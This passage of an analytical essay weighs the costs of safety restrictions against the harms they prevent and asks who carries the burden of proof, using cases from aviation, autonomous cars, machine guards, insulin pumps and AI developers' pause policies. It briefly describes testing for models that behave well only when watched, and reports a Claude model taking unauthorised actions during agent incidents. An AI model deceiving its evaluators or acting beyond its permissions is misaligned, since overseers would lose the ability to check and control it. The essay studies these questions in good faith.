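Bostrom's critics mostly dispute whom and what his model counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model includes only people alive today and measures their well-being instead of what they want. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance of a very long life. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

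A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied to critics there that counting only existing people is one of several moral views worth exploring, and that he would not defend it as correct overall.

Counting future people greatly lengthens the best wait. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the model gives a wait of 8 months. Suppose there are also 100 future people for every person alive today, each of whom will live 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, whenever it happens, and never exist if it fails. The best wait becomes about 56 years, because a delay doesn't shorten these people's lives but makes them more likely to exist. Bostrom notes that an earlier paper of his similarly concluded that very long delays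 can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction and future people count.

Counting future people doesn't always rule out taking a risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even higher risks.

Regardless of whose interests count, the value of a delay depends on how much safety research achieves in that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In its scenario, the final system would pose 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research, so the risk has to halve almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the developer devotes all its computing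 power to safety. Development would normally take 18 months, and the permitted delay extends this to 30. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the developer can later repeat its original development schedule with a smaller share of that power and devote more to safety. At the lowest productivity at which this plan meets both promises, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value of the service over five years.

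These figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the two promises.

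## What restriction has cost in practice

The break-even calculation needs real figures for the benefit lost to a restriction and the harm done by the fallback, but few organisations collect them. A serious accident leads to an investigation, whereas after a needless stop, operators usually restart the system and nobody studies what happened. The 2023 shutdown of Britain's flight-planning software was an exception because it was costly enough to prompt its own inquiry.

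### The British flight-planning failure

Airlines must file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace. Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends the plan to the countries concerned. In Britain, software at NATS, the main air traffic control company, picks out the part of the route in UK airspace for the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how this software stopped within about 20 seconds on 28 August 2023, a public holiday:

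1. At 8.32 a.m. the software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. Eurocontrol had added this one too, but the original plan did contain a DVL, namely Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and accepted it.
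4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software recognised that this was impossible and disconnected itself, so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself as well.

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but identical software, like the two guidance units on Ariane 5.

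Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The controllers' system also held four hours of processed data, so flights continued at first. But stored data become less accurate as aircraft change speed or route, and NATS had to use most of its manual capacity to update the data for flights already in the air. Eurocontrol limited traffic in UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from about 12.30 and 30 from 1 p.m. Automatic processing restarted at 2.27 p.m., and the last limits ended at 6.03 p.m.

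The shutdown worked as a safety measure, and nobody reported a safety incident that resulted directly from it. But the shutdown disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 passengers, about 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The review panel estimated the airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total cost at £75–100 million, or roughly £110 to £140 per affected passenger.

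The airline figure is fairly reliable because it is based on costs declared by airlines that carried over 80% of the people affected. Much less is known about passengers' own losses. The airlines declined to help the panel survey their customers, so the panel relied on interviews with 42 people. The interviews show what kinds of harm occurred, such as lost earnings and children separated from medicines packed in suitcases, but not how common each was.

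### The default and the slow recovery

Part of this cost came from the decision to stop everything, and part from the time it took to start again.

NATS (2023) defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not reject the plan when the effect of doing so was unknown, and that letting it through might have given controllers false information. NATS also told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. These are good reasons to hold back the faulty plan, but they are much weaker when applied to the thousands that followed it. The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set such a plan aside.

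In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 software would have done this, passing the plan to a person and carrying on with the rest. The supplier rewrote the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible, without NATS knowing. Britain had therefore had a partial restriction for about three years without realising it, which shows that one was feasible.

The software could set aside the first faulty plan and shut down only if another soon followed, which would suggest a wider fault. NATS had processed more than 15 million plans in five years without this problem, so by the 3/n bound it should affect fewer than one plan in 5 million. If such failures were independent, the chance of a second one within an hour would be about 1 in 6,000.

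That clean record offered limited reassurance, because at 3 million plans a year, even one failure per 5 million plans would mean a national shutdown every 20 months. The version that failed also dated only from 2021, so its own record was shorter than five years.

The recovery went as follows:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8.59 | The engineer on duty tries to restart the software |
| 9.06 | NATS first contacts a system expert, who is on call at home |
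| 11.47 | The expert arrives to carry out a full restart, which is impossible remotely |
| 11.53 | NATS contacts a design expert |
| 12.39 | NATS and the design expert speak to the manufacturer |
| 12.58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the faulty plan |
| 14.27 | Automatic processing restarts |

Restarting the software could not work because the system that delivered the plans kept each one at the front of its queue until the software confirmed that it had processed the plan. After every restart, the software received the same plan and shut down again. NATS could not leave the fallback state until someone removed the plan by hand, and its engineers did not know that this was necessary.

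Once the manufacturer joined, recovery took 1 hour 48 minutes. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 9.06, recovery at the same pace would have ended at 10.54, just before the first flight limits. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the manufacturer said that the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes. But even if recovery had taken another hour and a half, automatic processing would have resumed before the limit fell to 60 flights an hour. This suggests that most of the disruption came from the slow recovery. NATS waited four hours before calling the people who understood the fault, which the system's default of stopping did not require.

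NATS estimates that one remedy, keeping system experts on site at all times, would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year. To pay for itself, it would have to prevent a failure as costly as the one in 2023 every four to nine years. It might not have prevented that one, since an expert on site would only have reached the futile restart sooner. Employing enough staff to enter 80% of plans by hand in the busiest seven months would cost another £10.75 million a year, and NATS expects that they would make more errors. The panel recommended neither measure in full, though it saw a case for having experts on site in busy periods. Calling the manufacturer sooner and documenting more clearly how the systems connect would cost far less.

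The Civil Aviation Authority had chosen not to audit changes to this software, partly because it judged, correctly, that a failure was unlikely to endanger anyone. But a regulator that looks only for faults that allow unsafe operations will miss one that mainly restricts safe operations, and the panel recommended giving more weight to lost capacity. NATS also had little financial reason to worry about lost capacity, because it expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, around 2% of the total cost.

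### RAND's model of deaths from waiting

A restriction can also delay a new benefit. This loss is harder to measure than cancelled flights because it depends on what would have happened without the restriction.

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates the harm from restricting automated cars in the United States. It compares a permissive policy, which allows the cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, with stricter policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves made the comparison under about 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become.

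Over about 30 years, waiting to introduce autonomous vehicles led at best to about as many deaths as a permissive policy of introducing them sooner, and at worst to more than half a million extra. Over the first 15 years, the permissive policy led to fewer deaths in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

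RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios in detail:

| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles driven by these cars | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

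A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. If D people a year would die without automated cars, the cars drive a share s of all miles, and they are safer than human drivers by a fraction e, then the number of lives saved that year is

D × s × e

If D is 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of miles save 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles save 28,800. The early years directly save very few lives by comparison, but an early start matters because the larger reductions in deaths then come sooner.

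If D stays constant and s and e rise linearly between the dates in the table, adding s × e for every year to 2070 gives 21.0 for the permissive policy and 10.8 for the strict one. The ratio is 1.9, the same as the ratio of RAND's two totals, so the simplified version is close enough for testing the assumptions.

RAND's key assumption is that deployment speeds up improvement, because the cars learn from the miles they drive. Even if the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer than human drivers, when the strict policy's cars also reach that level, the permissive policy would still save almost 1.1 million lives. The exact speed of learning therefore matters little in this comparison, because the advantage comes mainly from giving people 20 more years to replace their old cars. But the early cars must improve eventually. If they always stayed 10% safer than human drivers, the permissive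 policy would save only about 130,000 lives, compared with 580,000 under the strict policy.

The model also assumes that regulators know when a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock had found that test driving alone could not show this, and Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Public reaction could matter even more. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. China halted new licences after the mass stoppage in Wuhan, which shows that one operator's failure can hold back others.

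RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. Readers can inspect the model's assumptions either way. Its results are forecasts, and 500 scenarios that share an assumption don't provide independent evidence for it.

### What robotaxi data add to the forecast

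RAND's forecast has not been tested directly, because no driverless cars that were 10% safer than human drivers went on general sale in 2020. The closest evidence is Waymo's published comparison of its own fleet with human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death and 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Both reductions would meet RAND's 75% threshold, but only the first would meet the 90% threshold. However, RAND's model counts only deaths, and Waymo does not yet have enough data to show how its fleet compares on deaths alone.

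The data allow a rough estimate of the harm from holding back a fleet that is already safer. In an earlier update, Waymo calculated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, stopping the fleet for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes if average human drivers covered the same miles. The number would be smaller if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home. It also depends on Waymo's benchmark, although the benchmark's method has passed peer review.

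Waymo's progress weakens one argument for a permissive policy, because cars can evidently become very good without mass deployment, at least on mapped city streets without snow. Its fleet drives only about one in every 15,000 American miles, yet its record on serious injuries is already better than RAND projected for 2035 in its permissive scenario. But Waymo drove hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, under permits that expanded in stages, rather than waiting until its cars were nearly perfect. This is closer to the middle course that Kalra favoured.

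The mix of crash types may be a sign of excessive caution. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it and made up 88 of the fleet's roughly 183 injury crashes. A car that brakes for nonexistent hazards would be more likely to have front-to-rear crashes. The published totals do not show how many began with such braking or which vehicle hit the other, so other explanations are equally possible.

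### Machine guards that workers bypass

A stricter safety device can prevent fewer accidents than a looser one if workers bypass it more often. Suppose one guard prevents 99% of accidents when in use but annoys workers so much that they bypass it half the time, while another prevents 90% and is bypassed a tenth of the time. If the danger is constant, the first guard prevents about 50% of accidents overall and the second 81%.

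German accident insurers investigated how often workers bypass protective devices on machines. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, combined a general survey of safety experts, which drew 940 responses, with an analysis of about 200 machines on which someone had disabled a guard. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report that the experts estimated, on average, that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%.

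Workers mostly bypassed guards while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, when they needed to watch moving parts closely. On some machines, certain tasks were impossible with the guard in place. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) notes that bypassing was also widespread on newer machines, many of which lacked a safe way to do these jobs. Workers also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did, and in many cases they faced no consequences.

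A later survey by the German statutory accident insurance organisation (DGUV), *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers defeated safeguards on 27% of machines, and on 10% permanently. The fall from 37% in the first survey does not show improvement, because that survey asked about devices in metalworking and the later one asked about machines in all industries. Still, 57% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade, and 19% thought it had become more common.

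The later survey also compares types of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Respondents who say workers defeat it frequently or permanently |
| --- | --- |
| Movable guard, such as a door that stops the machine when opened | 45% |
| Fixed guard, such as a fence | 32% |
| Protective device, such as a light barrier | 15% |

A light barrier stops the machine when a hand crosses a beam, so the worker can see the process and has no door to open and close. DGUV suggests that workers leave such devices alone because the devices interfere less with the work. That is plausible, but the devices may also be harder to bypass or fitted to different machines.

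It also matters whether managers tolerate defeated safeguards. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere.

All these figures are estimates rather than counts, and they come from people who chose to answer a questionnaire, many of them recruited at trade fairs or through social media. They are good evidence that the practice is common and fairly good evidence about the reasons. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated guards and cites this survey, but the survey cannot produce a yearly total. It asked only whether an accident or near accident had ever happened, and half of the respondents said yes.

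### Insulin pumps and automatic mode

Insulin pumps provide better data, because clinics and the devices record what people do. In a hybrid closed-loop system for type 1 diabetes, a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin. Too much insulin can be fatal, so the algorithm should act only on reliable readings. Users of the first commercial system, Medtronic's 670G, frequently had to do calibrations and finger-prick tests to keep it running automatically.

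*Closed-loop systems*, a review of the technology, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the system after 12 months and 30% of children after six. The main reasons included sensor errors, too many alarms and the work of calibration. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* also gives reasons such as supply problems, cost and discomfort, so the restrictions do not explain every case.

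The rate also varied between groups. In *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 10 of 71 children stopped using automatic mode. Among those who continued, it was active 78% of the time after four weeks, 69% after three months and 63% after six months, a decline that the number who quit doesn't show.

Giving up automatic mode can worsen a user's glucose control. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a three-month study of the 670G in which the share of time that users' glucose stayed in the target range rose from 60% to 67% in adolescents and from 69% to 74% in adults. A user who returned to their earlier results would lose between one and two hours in the target range every day. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received.

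The next model, the 780G, removed much of the problem. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. They left it 0.9 times a week on average, and the pump caused fewer than half of these exits. Users still did 3.4 finger-prick tests a day. Because this was a first report, it cannot show how many people will keep using the pump for years.

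A trial that compared the two models directly is stronger evidence. Adolescents and young adults had fewer alerts with the newer system and spent more time in the target range, with similar time at dangerously low glucose levels. Medtronic had therefore reduced the interruptions without an apparent loss of safety, which suggests that not all of the older pump's interruptions were needed to protect users.

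### Fewer requests and later interventions

People can also defeat a restriction without switching it off, by approving every request. Suppose an AI coding agent requests permission for 50 actions a day, and one in 1,000 would do harm. Approving every request would be right 99.9% of the time, and a harmful one would come up only about once in 20 working days. By then the user may have stopped reading the requests, in which case the approval step provides almost no protection.

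These numbers are invented, but one possible remedy is to let the agent work freely on an isolated copy of the project and ask only before an action that affects anything outside it. If that cut the requests to five a day and the harmful ones were still among them, one request in 100 would be harmful. With fewer requests to read, each more likely to be harmful, the user would have more reason to read them. The isolation has to be reliable, because nobody would be checking what happens inside the copy.

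The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment to act because its designers wanted it to interfere as little as possible with normal flying, so that pilots would have no reason to turn it off.

Acting automatically makes this late intervention possible. Take an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, which loses 100 metres of height every second. If it can curve upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40, or 1,000 metres, and loses another

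1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres

before it is level. An automatic system that needs one second to roll the aircraft and begin the pull-up must act at 234 metres above flat ground, plus a margin. A warning that gives the pilot three more seconds to react must sound at 534 metres. A pilot who deliberately dives to 300 metres before pulling up would hear that warning every time, but would never notice the automatic system.

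## Who carries the burden of proof

The evidence often does not show whether a system is safe or dangerous. The decision then depends on who carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the evidence. The system stays restricted if those who want to run it must prove it safe, and it runs if those who want to stop it must prove it dangerous.

### When the evidence settles nothing

Suppose a system is worth running only if it causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 runs. The 3/n bound gives the highest disaster rate that fits a clean record. A similar calculation gives the lowest rate that fits a bad one. After one disaster in n runs, the lower limit is the rate λ that would have had only a 5% chance of producing any disaster:

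1 − e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ ≈ 0.05/n

Someone who must show that a system is safe has to get the upper limit down to 0.1%, while someone who must show that it is dangerous has to get the lower limit above 0.1%.

| Record | Lower limit | Upper limit | If safety needs proof | If danger needs proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 runs, no disaster | 0 | 3% | Stop | Run |
| 100 runs, 1 disaster | 0.05% | 4.7% | Stop | Run |
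| 100 runs, 2 disasters | 0.36% | 6.3% | Stop | Stop |
| 3,000 runs, no disaster | 0 | 0.1% | Run | Run |

The two rules give different results for the first two records. Even a disaster within 100 runs does not prove that the system is too dangerous, because a system with a true disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 runs would have almost a 10% chance of such a record.

A person who can assign a single probability to the danger can apply the break-even rule directly, without a burden of proof. Organisations need a burden of proof because their members disagree about the probability and some of them gain from a particular answer.

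### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings had to seal the joints between the boosters' segments within a fraction of a second of ignition. The engineers expected the O-rings to be at about −2 °C. On the coldest earlier launch, at 12 °C, hot gas had leaked past a seal. In laboratory tests, a squeezed O-ring took 2.4 seconds to spring back into contact with the metal at 24 °C, and at 10 °C it had still not done so after ten minutes.

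NASA's managers replied that gas had also leaked on a flight at 24 °C, so the data did not establish that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers conferred in private, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, which he called the reverse of normal practice.

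The commission found that the discussion had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, among which temperature seemed not to matter. The full record looked different. All four flights at 17 °C or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 19 °C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300

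This is strong evidence that cold harmed the seals, and it was available that night. But no shuttle had flown in anything close to −2 °C, so nobody could prove either that a joint would fail at that temperature or that it would hold. If NASA had required proof that the joint would hold, it would have postponed the launch until a warmer day.

NASA's written procedures put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, since the contractor, Thiokol, had to confirm that its boosters were ready. One NASA manager said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. But under pressure to keep to a schedule, the managers reversed the burden in conversation, without changing any rule.

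### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The burden of proof also shifts when a regulator approves a system. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, Boeing had to show the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that the aircraft was safe. Once the FAA had certified it, anyone who wanted to ground it had to justify doing so.

In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't changed, according to an analysis that a congressional committee published a year later. The FAA had already ordered new instructions for pilots, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

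A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators had much the same public facts. Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after take-off within five months, and nobody yet knew why the second had crashed. China grounded the type the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. On 12 March the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the type on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

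China and the EU treated the similarity between the two 737 MAX crashes as enough reason to ground the plane. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. It grounded the plane only a day or two later, and no other 737 MAX crashed in that time, but a few days' grounding would have done far less harm than a third crash.

After regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing again had to show that the aircraft was safe, which took about 20 months, until November 2020. Regulators required far less evidence to ground the aircraft than to let it fly again. This makes sense when wrongly permitting a system does much more harm than wrongly restricting it.

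### Affirmative safety for AI

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should carry the burden from the start. A regulator would list the main risks and set an acceptable level for each. A developer would have to show that its work keeps every risk below that level before it could develop or deploy a model. The paper offers these levels as illustrations:

| Risk | Example of an acceptable level |
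| --- | --- |
| Biological weapons; major cyberattacks; widespread loss of control over AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread discrimination; misinformation that threatens democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

The model for this is nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper also quotes Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, who wrote that the worn seals and gas leaks on earlier flights were "warnings that something is wrong". The wear and leaks had caused no disaster, but nobody fully understood them, so the earlier successes did not show that the next flight would be safe.

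A developer's case would combine evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training with evidence about the organisation, such as its security and emergency plans. One proposed test addresses models that behave well only when there are signs that someone is watching. Testers train two models, one of them deceptive, to give the same answers in a set of situations, then ask the developer to identify the deceptive one from the models' internal workings. A developer who guessed would pass one such test half the time, but would pass ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

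It is much harder to see how anyone could demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n bound, direct testing would take 300,000 trials without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, as in the calculation for pairs of sensors, but AI developers have few comparable rates. Attackers also adapt, so a filter that blocked 99% of dangerous requests last month may block a smaller share today.

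The example levels don't come with a time period either. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model, and companies released 1,000 models over a decade, the total risk would be about 1%. A regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers.

These difficulties weaken the numbers more than the proposal. A developer that can't give a reliable figure can still explain why it believes a model is safe, and a regulator can reject a poor explanation. If critics carry the burden instead, they have to show that a model is unsafe when the developer owns it and may not let them run the tests they need.

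### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, voluntarily took on part of the burden of proof. In September 2023 it published a policy that its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

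Anthropic's policy named dangerous capabilities in advance and attached a set of safeguards to each. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set, called ASL-3, which included filters for material on chemical and biological weapons. It adopted these safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make such a weapon, although it had not established that the model could.

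Anthropic (2026) uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests do not establish whether a model's risk is high or low. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

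Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it had to rule the danger out and the results did not do so. The same results made a weak case to governments and competitors, whom Anthropic had to persuade that the danger was real.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the unconditional promise. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold;
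- governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had made little progress;
- the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

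The policy replaces the promise with a set of plans that Anthropic intends to follow regardless of its competitors and a set of recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations resemble affirmative safety. For example, a developer whose AI could sabotage important work should make "a strong argument" that the AI won't do so in ways that make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone. Its own plans include safety goals that are public but not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

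Anthropic stated in a later revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

In its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

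The old promise had a related weakness, since Anthropic judged whether it had met the conditions and could rewrite them, which it did before the strictest requirements applied. Still, Anthropic credits the promise with forcing it to develop the ASL-3 filters, and outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a stated rule. They have much less to compare it with when the company can choose whether to pause.

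### How Anthropic has used its discretion

Anthropic has since paused twice. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. In that case, the pause came after evidence of danger.

The second pause began without an incident. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The reason it gave was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier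 one concerned only that model, while the filing concerned the company's research as a whole.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next generation of models in January instead of November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

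These restrictions are real and cautious by default. But "satisfied" and "improve" are not measurable standards, and Anthropic itself decides when it has met them.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on that model's successors. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A waiting period gives testers time, but if it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests find, nobody has to show that the model is safe. A rule that extended the wait until the developer had answered the testers' concerns would put the burden of proof back on the developer.

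### OpenAI and the staged release of GPT-2

Within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI adopted a similar framework. Under the version published in April 2025, OpenAI could already relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change publicly and judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

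OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 over similar concerns about rogue agents. But in June it argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that decisions about the general pace "should not be left to any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. This view is reasonable, but companies remain free to proceed until governments decide.

A limit can end without proof of safety, as happened in an older case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Over the following months it published larger versions and gave selected research partners access to the largest.

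In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had initially withheld the model because harm was possible, but now treated the absence of demonstrated harm as enough reason to release it. The lack of observed misuse of the smaller versions was relevant but weak evidence, since people who generate spam rarely disclose their methods.

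Holding the model back had also become less useful because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August. GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than some had feared, so the restriction probably prevented little harm, though it also had few drawbacks. The nine-month delay did let researchers study how well people and software could detect the model's text, which would have been valuable if the danger had been greater.

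### If a careful developer stops alone

The main objection to restraint by a single developer is that others will build the same thing anyway, as the Brown University model illustrates. Anthropic used this argument in June 2026, when it called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. It said that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a joint pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

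Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the objection in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that the race may be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. Many people instead see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

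In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the calculation, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and a shared outcome at 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
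| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5)/2 = 0.35 |

The country should match its rival, whether that means rushing or holding back. If it is unsure what the rival will do, it should hold back when it thinks the rival is more than 46% likely to hold back. Inspections and other ways to verify a rival's restraint can therefore change the decision without changing anyone's goals.

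The result depends on how bad the country thinks its rival's victory would be. If it values that outcome below one ninth, and values the shared outcome halfway between the two victories, it does better by rushing even when its rival holds back. A government that sees no risk of extinction would rush in any case. Carlsmith acknowledges that such beliefs could make the real situation worse than either game.

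This supports the objection in part. A developer that stops while its competitors rush may achieve little, and it can only afford to wait for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the objection assumes that competitors will not respond, and a public pause could make them more willing to slow down, as could a conditional commitment like the one in Anthropic's policy. (Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the November delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected a short pause to ruin the company.)

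The objection also assumes that the careful developer makes the field safer by staying ahead. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Some former allies of Anthropic think the acceleration has been the larger effect. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they believe it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself.

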